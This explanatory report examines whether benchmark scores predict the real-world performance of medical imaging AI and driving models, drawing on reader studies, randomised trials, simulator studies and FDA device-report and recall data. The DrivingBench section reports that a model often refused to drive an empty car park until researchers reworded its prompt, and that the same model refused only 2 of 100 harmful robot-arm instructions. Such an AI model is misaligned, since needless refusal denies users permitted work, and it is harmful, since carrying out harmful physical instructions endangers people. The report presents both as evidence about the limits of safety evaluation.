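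Some apparent automation bias is people and software independently making the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested for this by generating AI suggestions in every consultation but hiding them from some doctors. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 40% of the time if they didn't. The 17-point difference could be due to chance, whereas a study without this comparison might have attributed the full 57% to the AI.

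A clinician can interpret an image correctly and still make the wrong decision about the patient's care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Scoring only their image interpretation would not have revealed these changes.

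Doctors also sometimes reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus did so and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, about twice as often as correct advice helped them avoid an error. A more accurate AI would not have prevented these mistakes, because its advice was already correct.

Clinicians can use language models effectively. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists used DeepSeek-R1 to reach a diagnosis from written findings of brain MRI scans. They changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, 104 of them correctly, which raised accuracy from 77% to 93%.

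### What trials can measure

Reader studies usually end with a diagnosis. A randomised trial can follow patients for years and find out which cancers everyone missed.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary mammography screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening.

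| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI screening was acceptably close to ordinary screening, defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI screening was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary screening, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI screening passed. The trial did not establish that AI screening reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

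The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation because the published rates imply that the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Even so, the AI group did about as well or better on each main measure, with less work for radiologists. A benchmark of stored images could not have established this, because the result depends on how radiologists used the AI and what happened to the women afterwards.

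England started a larger trial in November. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### A faster report without a faster diagnosis

An imaging model's promising early results can disappear when more patients are studied. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts, tested software called qXR that moves abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. In interim results from 2024, patients waited 27 days for a CT scan with AI and 32 without, according to AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. In the full trial, the median wait was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026).

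The software did speed up the step it was designed for. The median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UHB's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But saving 13 hours makes little difference to a wait of several weeks, and the hospitals changed nothing else about the route to diagnosis. The study by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, therefore evaluates one way of using the software and provides little evidence about how accurately the software reads X-rays.

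*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial, published this month, of women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI had classed as high-risk. Those who had an MRI scan as a result had an "early detection failure" rate less than a fifth that of those who did not. Because AI had selected both groups, the comparison mostly measures the benefit of the MRI.

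Accuracy can also fail to carry over to new patients. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested fracture software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. In 86 instances most of the radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. In 52 of those 76, the software had missed a fracture. Using the software made the radiologists agree with one another more often, which a hospital could mistake for greater accuracy.

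### Selecting a model and justifying its use

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that developers should use benchmarks only to identify promising candidates, never to help justify deployment. They point out that many top-scoring models have failed at apparently related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They call for more prospective studies, which follow a system in use, and for policies that reward them.

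The examples show that a high score is not sufficient, and Bean and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The examples are weaker evidence about how often scores mislead, since anyone can collect successes and failures that fit either view. An earlier abstract of the paper made the more cautious claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. Estimating how well benchmarks predict readiness would require many systems with both a benchmark score and a trial result, and trials are rare. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials.

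Other researchers think better benchmarks can close part of the gap. Alaa and colleagues want evidence that medical benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, and Gu and colleagues want designers to document likely failure modes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) offers a checklist, after finding that many existing medical benchmarks neglect robustness and whether a model can identify when its answers are uncertain.

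Raman and colleagues propose a form called a BenchmarkCard, on which a benchmark's designer records who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary information, whether there is one exchange or several, who makes the final decision, and what outcome counts as success. A hospital then marks which answers also apply to its own use. For the test in the UK study, the hospital would note that patients write their own questions and make their own decisions.

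The card starts a staged evaluation. The hospital collects a sample of real conversations, measures how much performance drops on them, and improves the model or the test where the drop is large. It then ranks the remaining assumptions about human behaviour and tests the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials. Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that this costs too much by arguing that a few samples are enough to test many task assumptions, and that the results show where an expensive trial is needed.

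Imaging departments already use a similar sequence. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a model at the Montreal Heart Institute that estimates how well the heart pumps from X-ray films of its arteries. The hospital first ran the model silently, hiding its results from clinicians, then displayed the results and monitored their use. A silent run can reveal errors on local patients without putting them at risk, but not automation bias.

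The evidence for this approach is still thin. Raman and colleagues analysed one trial after the fact, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions. Their analysis supports the claim that more realistic conversations would have exposed a substantial part of the drop before any trial. It does not support their suggestion that a hospital can safely deploy a model once the gap is small, because a model that is wrong half the time both on the benchmark and with patients has no gap.

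## Do test scores track how safely a model drives?

Models that do better on driving tests also tend to drive better in simulation, but the correlation is weaker among strong models. In one comparison, scores for avoiding collisions predicted simulated driving less well than scores for making progress. Almost all of this evidence comes from tests designed for driving. No published study appears to compare models' scores on general safety benchmarks with how the same models drive, and few studies check simulator results against driving on real roads.

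### High scores with no image

Many tests of driving VLMs consist of questions about road images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models use the images to answer. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has about 20,500 questions on what other road users are doing, what they will do next, how the car should respond and how the car is about to move. The researchers tested 12 VLMs with clean images, with 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur and a failed camera, and with a completely black image.

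On open-ended questions about prediction and planning, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score when given a black image. An AI judge graded the answers and gave credit for good explanations, so fluent guesses could score well. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy, which avoids this problem, for five of the models.

| | Other road users, with image | Other road users, black image | Car's own movement, with image | Car's own movement, black image |
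|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 60% | 26% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5 | 57% | 59% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59% | 57% | 30% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60% | 24% | 23% | 37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55% | 35% | 34% | 24% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| People | 93% | – | 70% | – |

GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL score equally well on questions about other road users' movements when they have the image. Without it, GPT-4o's accuracy doesn't drop, while Qwen2-VL's drops by 36 points. GPT-4o may therefore not have needed the image, which we can tell only from testing without it. The results for the car's own movement are less alarming than they look, because most models barely beat guessing on those questions even with the image and so had little accuracy to lose.

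Driving benchmarks that reuse older data can give high scores to blind guessing. DriveBench takes its questions from an older dataset, DriveLM-nuScenes, in which "going straight" is the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. A model can get that score by always giving this answer, without using the images. A model that reads road scenes moderately well might score about the same, and accuracy alone could not distinguish the two. Training on the dataset makes the problem worse, because a model can easily reduce its errors by repeating the most common answer.

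Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, so the 78.6% does not directly explain the scores in the table. But a model can still guess which way an object is moving from the wording of many questions, which name the camera that captured the object and give the object's coordinates in the frame.

People's accuracy fell sharply when the images were damaged, while most models' accuracy barely changed. This stability is partly a sign that the models, like some of the medical models, were not relying on the image. Some models behaved more cautiously when the question mentioned the damage. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, expressed more uncertainty in its answers, and its accuracy fell by an average of 20 points.

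### Recorded drives and live control

A model that interprets every picture correctly may still drive badly. Questions about pictures are a form of open-loop test, which uses recorded data, so the model's output doesn't affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and its actions affect the situations it then has to handle.

An open-loop test never exposes a car's drift off course, because each new frame starts from where the human driver actually was. If a model steers one degree off course and nothing corrects it, the car is almost 0.9 metres from its line after 50 metres. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls the underlying problem distribution shift. A model that learned from people who kept to the middle of the lane has no examples of how to recover from the edge, so one small error can lead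 to a situation it handles worse, and then to a larger error. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process taking a car off the road.

Open-loop accuracy, which measures how well a model's predictions match recorded driving, can be a misleading guide to how well the model drives. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction errors could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Prediction error correlated much more strongly with driving performance when they chose better test data and a better error measure.

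That study used the simplest towns in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on 36 longer and more complex routes and found an even weaker correlation. They attribute this partly to recorded driving being nearly all uneventful, so the rare moments that matter barely affect the average. The usual error measure also counts drifting a metre to the left the same as drifting a metre to the right, even if there is a lorry on the left.

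Their remedy gives more weight to errors that occur when the model is unsure. They run the model several times on each frame with random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much its outputs vary. In simplified form:

weighted error = average of (variance^γ × error)

Here γ sets the weight of the variance. A measure combining such errors improved the correlation with simulated driving by over 13% compared with earlier measures.

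AD-MLP, a small network that plans a path without camera images, is an extreme case of the gap. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AD-MLP did exceptionally well on the open-loop benchmark nuScenes, where about 75% of the scenes involve only driving straight. In a closed-loop test, it successfully completed none of the 220 simulated routes.

### VLMs at the wheel

*DriveHierarchy* tests whether VLMs that answer driving questions well can also drive. Fifteen models answered 14,000 questions and then drove 100 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In the driving test, each model received a front view, a view from above and navigation cues, and had to output control signals.

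The questions fall into three groups. Perception questions ask what is in a single scene and how far away it is. Memory questions require a model to combine several cameras or moments, for example to count each car only once. Reasoning questions ask what will happen next or in what order events occurred. The intervals in the table are rough estimates based on the number of models.

| Question group | Rank correlation with driving score | Approximate 95% interval |
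|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.664 | 0.23 to 0.88 |
| Memory | 0.596 | 0.12 to 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 0.418 | −0.12 to 0.77 |

Models that scored higher on perception and memory questions generally drove better. The intervals overlap too much to establish that perception scores predict driving performance better than reasoning scores do, although the paper interprets the difference that way.

All of the models drove very badly. The driving score multiplies three parts:

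driving score = route progress × safety × efficiency

On what appears to be a 100-point scale, the best model scored 12.6, the median model 1.1 and the worst 0.02. These scores are lower than an average would be because the parts are multiplied, so a model that earned half marks on each part would score 12.5. But even the median score of 1.1 corresponds to about 22% on each part. Eight of the 15 models scored between 0.3 and 1.3, so much of the ranking is among models that failed almost completely.

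Several models changed places between the questions and the road.

| Model | Rank on questions | Rank on driving | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 1 | 2 | 9.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 1 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 11 | 0.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 9B | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| ReasonDrive 7B | 12 | 4 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 14 | 7 | 1.2 |

ReasonDrive is one of two models in the study specialized for driving. If the study had compared models only on questions, as AutoTrust did, ReasonDrive would have ranked behind 11 others. The smallest InternVL3.5 model also drove slightly better than the versions with 8 and 38 billion parameters, even though both larger versions scored higher on the questions.

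General ability could explain part of the correlation. Model size alone has a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the driving score, compared with 0.63 for the overall question score. After controlling for size, the correlation between the question and driving scores falls to about 0.45, which could be due to chance because there are only 15 models.

### Does improving the answers improve the driving?

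The same researchers also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. They trained separate versions of one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, on groups of questions it had answered poorly. None of the versions was trained on the driving task itself.

| Training questions | Change in overall question score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9 |
| Perception | +2.1 | 4.9 |
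| Memory | +0.4 | 5.2 |
| Predicting outcomes | +7.1 | 4.6 |
| All of these | +20.9 | 8.0 |

Every version drove better than the original, so training a model to answer driving questions can improve its control of a car. The results are weaker evidence that the question score measures the ability that improved. Among the three versions trained on a single group, the smaller the rise in question score, the larger the improvement in driving. The driving gains may come from something all the training had in common, such as familiarity with road images or practice at giving answers in a fixed format. A version trained on unrelated questions about the same images would help test this, but the study did not include one.

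The version trained on everything also shows that a score can rise without an equal gain in driving. It scored about 66 on the questions, more than 11 points above any other model in the study, but two of the untrained models drove better than it did.

### A worked example with eight driving systems

Purpose-built driving networks drive much better than general VLMs, so they are more useful for testing whether scores predict driving performance among competent systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that gives a system real sensor recordings and checks its plan for the next four seconds. In Bench2Drive, systems drive 220 short routes in CARLA, where other road users react to them.

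NAVSIM's main score, called PDMS, combines five measures:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for "no at-fault collision", and DAC for staying within the drivable area. A plan that hits another road user has an NC of 0, which makes the whole score 0. TTC measures whether the car avoids coming within about a second of a collision, C measures comfort, and EP ("ego progress") measures how far the car gets along its route. A plan that gets 0.8 for progress and full marks on everything else scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or about 0.92.

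The table ranks the systems on both benchmarks. The last column is the squared difference between the two ranks.

| System | PDMS (rank) | Bench2Drive driving score (rank) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.0 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.2 (1) | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.8 (5) | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.2 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.9 (4) | 1 |
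| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.7 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 60.0 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.8 (8) | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) = 0.905

This is a strong correlation, much stronger than the one for an older measure, how far a plan strays from the human driver's path. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between that distance and driving score among seven systems, though the correlation calculated from their table is about −0.14. The correlation should be negative, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but both values are too weak to be useful.

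The correlation of 0.905 depends heavily on the weaker systems. All the disagreement is among the top five, and the bottom three are in the same order on both benchmarks. For the top five alone,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.60

A random ordering of five systems would agree at least this well about one time in six. This is another case of range restriction. PDMS is good at separating UniAD from SparseDriveV2, but it would be much less useful to a carmaker choosing among the leading systems.

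Wang and colleagues did not include iPad, Guo and colleagues' system, which has a PDMS of 91.7 and a Bench2Drive score of 65.0. Adding it as a ninth system weakens the result further, giving a correlation of 0.83 for all nine systems and 0.43 for the top six. Guo and colleagues trained iPad separately on each benchmark's data, so its two scores come from two trained models with the same design.

Chance also affects how systems rank. Wang and colleagues estimate that a system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Guan and colleagues treat scores like PDMS as proxy evidence and recommend reporting them with closed-loop results.

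### Progress predicts better than avoiding collisions

NAVSIM's collision measure, which buyers interested in safety might look at first, had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive driving score. The correlation was 0.59 for time to collision, 0.71 for staying within the drivable area and 0.83 for progress. Wang and colleagues also found that the product of the progress and drivable-area measures, which includes no collision measure, predicted the ranking as well as the full PDMS.

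One reason is that the systems' collision scores in NAVSIM range only from 97.8 to 99.5, so a handful of scenes can change the order. Another is that SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises to about 0.67.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, which they say leads to penalties for driving too slowly. Their paper gives two reasons to doubt this. On NAVSIM, SafeDrive made more progress than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, both of which beat it on Bench2Drive. And under the scoring rules the paper describes for these eight systems, slow driving counts towards a separate efficiency measure, not the driving score. Caution may still have kept SafeDrive from finishing some routes, but the published scores do not show whether it did.

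The outcome measure itself also favours progress. For each route, Bench2Drive calculates

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalties

The penalty factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, while one that stops safely after 40% of the route and goes no further scores 40. Unsurprisingly, then, a measure of progress predicts this score well. To find out whether NAVSIM's collision measure predicts collisions, researchers would need to compare it with the number of collisions in the closed-loop test.

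Guo and colleagues found a more worrying result for iPad when they compared versions of the driving system saved at 20 points late in its training. Versions with better open-loop scores for progress or better total scores generally drove better in closed-loop simulation, but versions with better scores for avoiding collisions generally drove worse.

Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because road users in a recording cannot react. If a planned path pulls out in front of a recorded car, that car keeps going and the test counts a collision, whereas in a closed-loop simulation the car might brake. An open-loop test can therefore penalise normal assertive driving and reward a car that waits too long. However, the saved versions came from the same system and were probably very similar, and the outcome again included progress. The negative correlation is a reason not to select a version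 by its open-loop collision score, but it does not mean that avoiding collisions makes a car less safe.

Open-loop results can be more reliable within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite research from Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as the developers added data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs, so a developer improving its own system may learn more from an open-loop test than a buyer comparing rival products.

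### From the simulator to the road

A closed-loop score comes from a simulator. Guan and colleagues list several things it cannot establish alone, including whether the results hold on real roads and how a system handles rare real-world situations. Yang and colleagues call the shortage of tests on real vehicles an open problem.

Some studies have found that simulation closely matches reality, but only on narrow questions. *RealEngine* (2025) gave planning systems real sensor data and then simulated data for the same scenes, and the planners' scores differed by only about 1%. This suggests the simulated images were realistic enough for those planners. Other road users did not react in that test, so it provides no evidence about how a system handles live traffic.

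*Sim2Val* (2025) compared simulation with test drives of a real car. The researchers replayed two seconds of each recorded event and let a simulator continue for eight more. Measures such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane correlated highly with those from the real drive. The events included intersections, bends and stops, so the result supports using simulation for ordinary driving over a few seconds. Collisions are much rarer, and a simulator that reproduces lane-keeping may not reproduce them.

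Simulators can also make a system look worse than it is. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran one driving system in the real world, in a standard simulator and in a simulator with more realistic images. The system failed the scenario every time in the standard simulator, but with the realistic images it completed every run and stayed closer to its real-world path. These preliminary results suggest that a low simulator score may partly reflect unfamiliar graphics. The same could be true of the very low scores in DriveHierarchy, which also uses CARLA.

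*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test that needs less computation than a full closed-loop simulator and whose scores correlate highly with the simulator's. The test is therefore a good substitute for that simulator, but any mismatch between the simulator and real roads remains.

Aich and colleagues also tested their error measure outside simulation, using a large remote-controlled car on an uneven path with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. The correlation improved more than it had in CARLA. The test was safer than one with a full-sized car in traffic, but also much easier.

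### Four general models in a real car

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested general VLMs by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a car park. The models received camera images and chose the steering and speed, with a safety driver ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation.

GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. A teenage driver would need less than a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its best attempt, Grok 4.6 got 11% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 6%. Each model was tested in only one conversation, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

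Some failures were errors of perception, such as misjudging which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Others happened because the car kept moving while a model generated its next command, so a sensible command could arrive too late. In an early development run, the car travelled 2.4 metres in that time. Tests that mark written answers don't detect failures caused by delay.

Two of the four models correctly described their mistakes after an attempt, and would have received full marks on a benchmark question about those mistakes, but then drove much as they had before.

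During the study's development, GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive in the empty car park until the researchers revised the prompt and the tools. Yet in RoboHarm, a separate test that Ramabadran and colleagues cite, the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. General safety suites give a lot of weight to refusals, but for this model, a refusal depended on how the researchers presented the task and was a poor guide to how dangerous the task was.

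### The missing link to general suites

The closest related work, *VLM4VLA* (2026), examines whether a VLM's scores on standard tests of general ability predict how well it controls a robot after further training. Its results for different VLMs were inconsistent across tasks. Even a clear result would apply to general ability scores, not safety scores.

Comparing safety-suite scores directly with driving safety would be hard at present. General VLMs can be tested on a safety suite, but most of them drive so badly that they differ little in how safely they drive. Purpose-built systems such as SparseDriveV2 drive much better but cannot be tested on a safety suite. The most suitable candidates are VLMs that have been trained to drive and can still hold a conversation. Researchers would need to run both the safety suite and the driving test on the trained versions. They would also need to count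 collisions separately from route completion. Otherwise, a suite that favoured cautious models could appear to predict bad driving because those models finished fewer routes.

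## What goes wrong with imaging AI after clearance?

Most problems that US regulators have recorded with AI medical devices involve software faults, poor input data or misuse. Few reports clearly describe a model misreading an image, but this is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because regulators designed the reporting system for equipment that breaks. Nearly all of the records also concern devices that a general benchmark suite cannot test.

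### Who has to report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected harm from medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives more than two million device reports a year, according to Healthcare Brew's *Recall Roundup* (2026). The duty to report depends on who discovers the problem.

| Reporter | What they must report |
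|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again |
| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and malfunctions to the manufacturer |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer |
| Doctors' offices, individual clinicians, patients | Nothing, but they can report voluntarily |

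Hospitals have not always met these duties. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 of them after surgical tools spread uterine cancer and endoscopes spread infections. Fenske (2017) writes that MAUDE contained no matching report for either problem, and that some hospitals had no procedure for filing one.

The FDA announced this year that a new platform, AEMS, would replace MAUDE by the end of May. The change may have been delayed, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared in August. The FDA promised faster publication and easier searching, but announced no new reporting requirements.

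### From a missed finding to a report

A missed finding reaches MAUDE only if someone discovers it, traces it to the software, considers it reportable and files a report.

Finding an imaging AI's errors after clearance usually requires a deliberate check. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, researchers ran commercial AI software on 990 CT scans and compared its results with their own classification. The software failed to detect relevant lesions in 23 scans and put six more in too low a risk category, a false-negative rate of 14%. It missed none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study, and all 29 scans counted as negative under newer criteria. In ordinary use, these misses would probably have gone unreported.

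Another obstacle is defining a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, because the estimate allows a 20% chance of that outcome. If the software gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong, but MAUDE collects single cases, and no single case reveals the problem. The paper also points out that doctors may ignore a tool they find unhelpful, which nobody has to report.

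The number of reports therefore depends on much more than how often a device fails:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported

The number of reports about a program in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, doesn't show how often the program fails, partly because MAUDE doesn't count uses. Suppose one program reads a million scans and misses something on 1 in 100, and 1 in 5,000 of those misses is reported. Another reads 10,000 scans and misses something on 1 in 1,000, but its maker finds and reports every miss. The first program gets two reports and the second gets ten, although the second misses things a tenth as often. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA tells readers not to use the reports to calculate rates, track rates over time or compare devices.

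The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA received eight reports about the device in the roughly three years before its manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. At least ten of the later reports describe injuries. The AI may have made the device less safe, but surgeons may also have used it more or reported problems more readily. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and the device's owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury.

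### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products that don't interpret medical scans account for 63% of the reports. One identifies bacteria in laboratory samples and the other measures blood sugar. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but the true share appears to be lower, because the four largest product categories in their table account for only 82%.

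None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, so investigators cannot easily tell whether a device is failing at one hospital because its patients differ from those in the training data. Seventy-three percent also do not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Both of the reports classified as deaths say the death was unrelated to the device.

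Few reports involve imaging software. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, found no reports or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI devices in ten product categories. These include 83 triage programs, which alert radiologists to urgent scans. The true count may not be zero, because Babic and colleagues list two reports in the triage category, one of them an injury. Even so, the number is implausibly low for software that is expected to miss some findings. Hardian Health attributes it to underreporting by manufacturers and users. By contrast, it found 137 reports in the category that covers HeartFlow's software for simulating blood flow in the heart. It attributes those reports to the company's regular internal reviews.

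Estimates of how many reports concern the AI itself range widely:

- Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, a review in *npj Digital Medicine*, classified 25.2% of reports as possibly related to AI.
- Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 events, of which 11% involved device problems, including algorithms, and 82% involved acquiring the data that the AI needed.
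- Reuters found 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 (8%) mention software, algorithms or programming.

These categories differ, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. Some of the data problems could also be relevant to general suites, which test whether models cope with degraded images. But a scanner's failure to produce any image is not evidence about the model.

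Reports can also overstate how often the AI was at fault. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one of these events. It attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that conclusion.

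### What a recall records

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or removal of a product that breaks FDA rules. Most are voluntary, and many require only a software update. The FDA classifies recalls from Class I, for a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, to Class III, where harm is unlikely. Some recalls have more to do with missing approval than with poor performance. In June 2025, Fujifilm recalled 293 mammography systems because an unapproved image-processing function was switched on, according to RecallCheck's *ASPRIRE Cristalle Mammography System*.

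*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, examines the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 42% and use error for 1%, while 23% were still under investigation. The FDA's records have no separate category for a trained model's errors, so "software design" could mean a program that crashes or a neural network that misses tumours.

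The most widely cited figures come from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records and found 182 recall events across 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. That category is the closest to what a benchmark tests, but it also includes errors in devices that don't use images.

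About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, but manufacturers recalled about 3.4% of all devices in their first year. Lee and colleagues were comparing how early recalls happen, not how many devices have one, although Reuters describes the 43% as about twice the recall rate of similar devices. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

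### Missing validation and the risk of recall

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones (2.4 to 14.6). Each figure is adjusted for the other factor, as well as for medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020.

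A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, and estimated hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups of devices reach their first recall. The last column below gives its estimates for a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no earlier safety reports.

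| Clinical study before clearance | Devices | With a recall | Estimated chance of recall within a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to have a recall in the raw figures, but their estimated risk was only about a third higher after adjustment for other characteristics. For devices with missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as a raised risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Their method is also designed to pull weak associations towards zero, so confounding may not explain the whole drop between the raw and adjusted figures.

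Confounding is a serious problem for both studies. Ren and colleagues found the strongest association with hardware. Of the devices that combine software and hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software, and the hazard ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. If scanners with added AI features are less likely to have a clinical study, missing validation could appear to raise recall risk simply because scanners have more parts that can fail.

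Ren and colleagues did not adjust for company type, which could skew their results in the other direction. Public companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units, which gives faults more chances to appear, or have larger departments for finding and correcting them.

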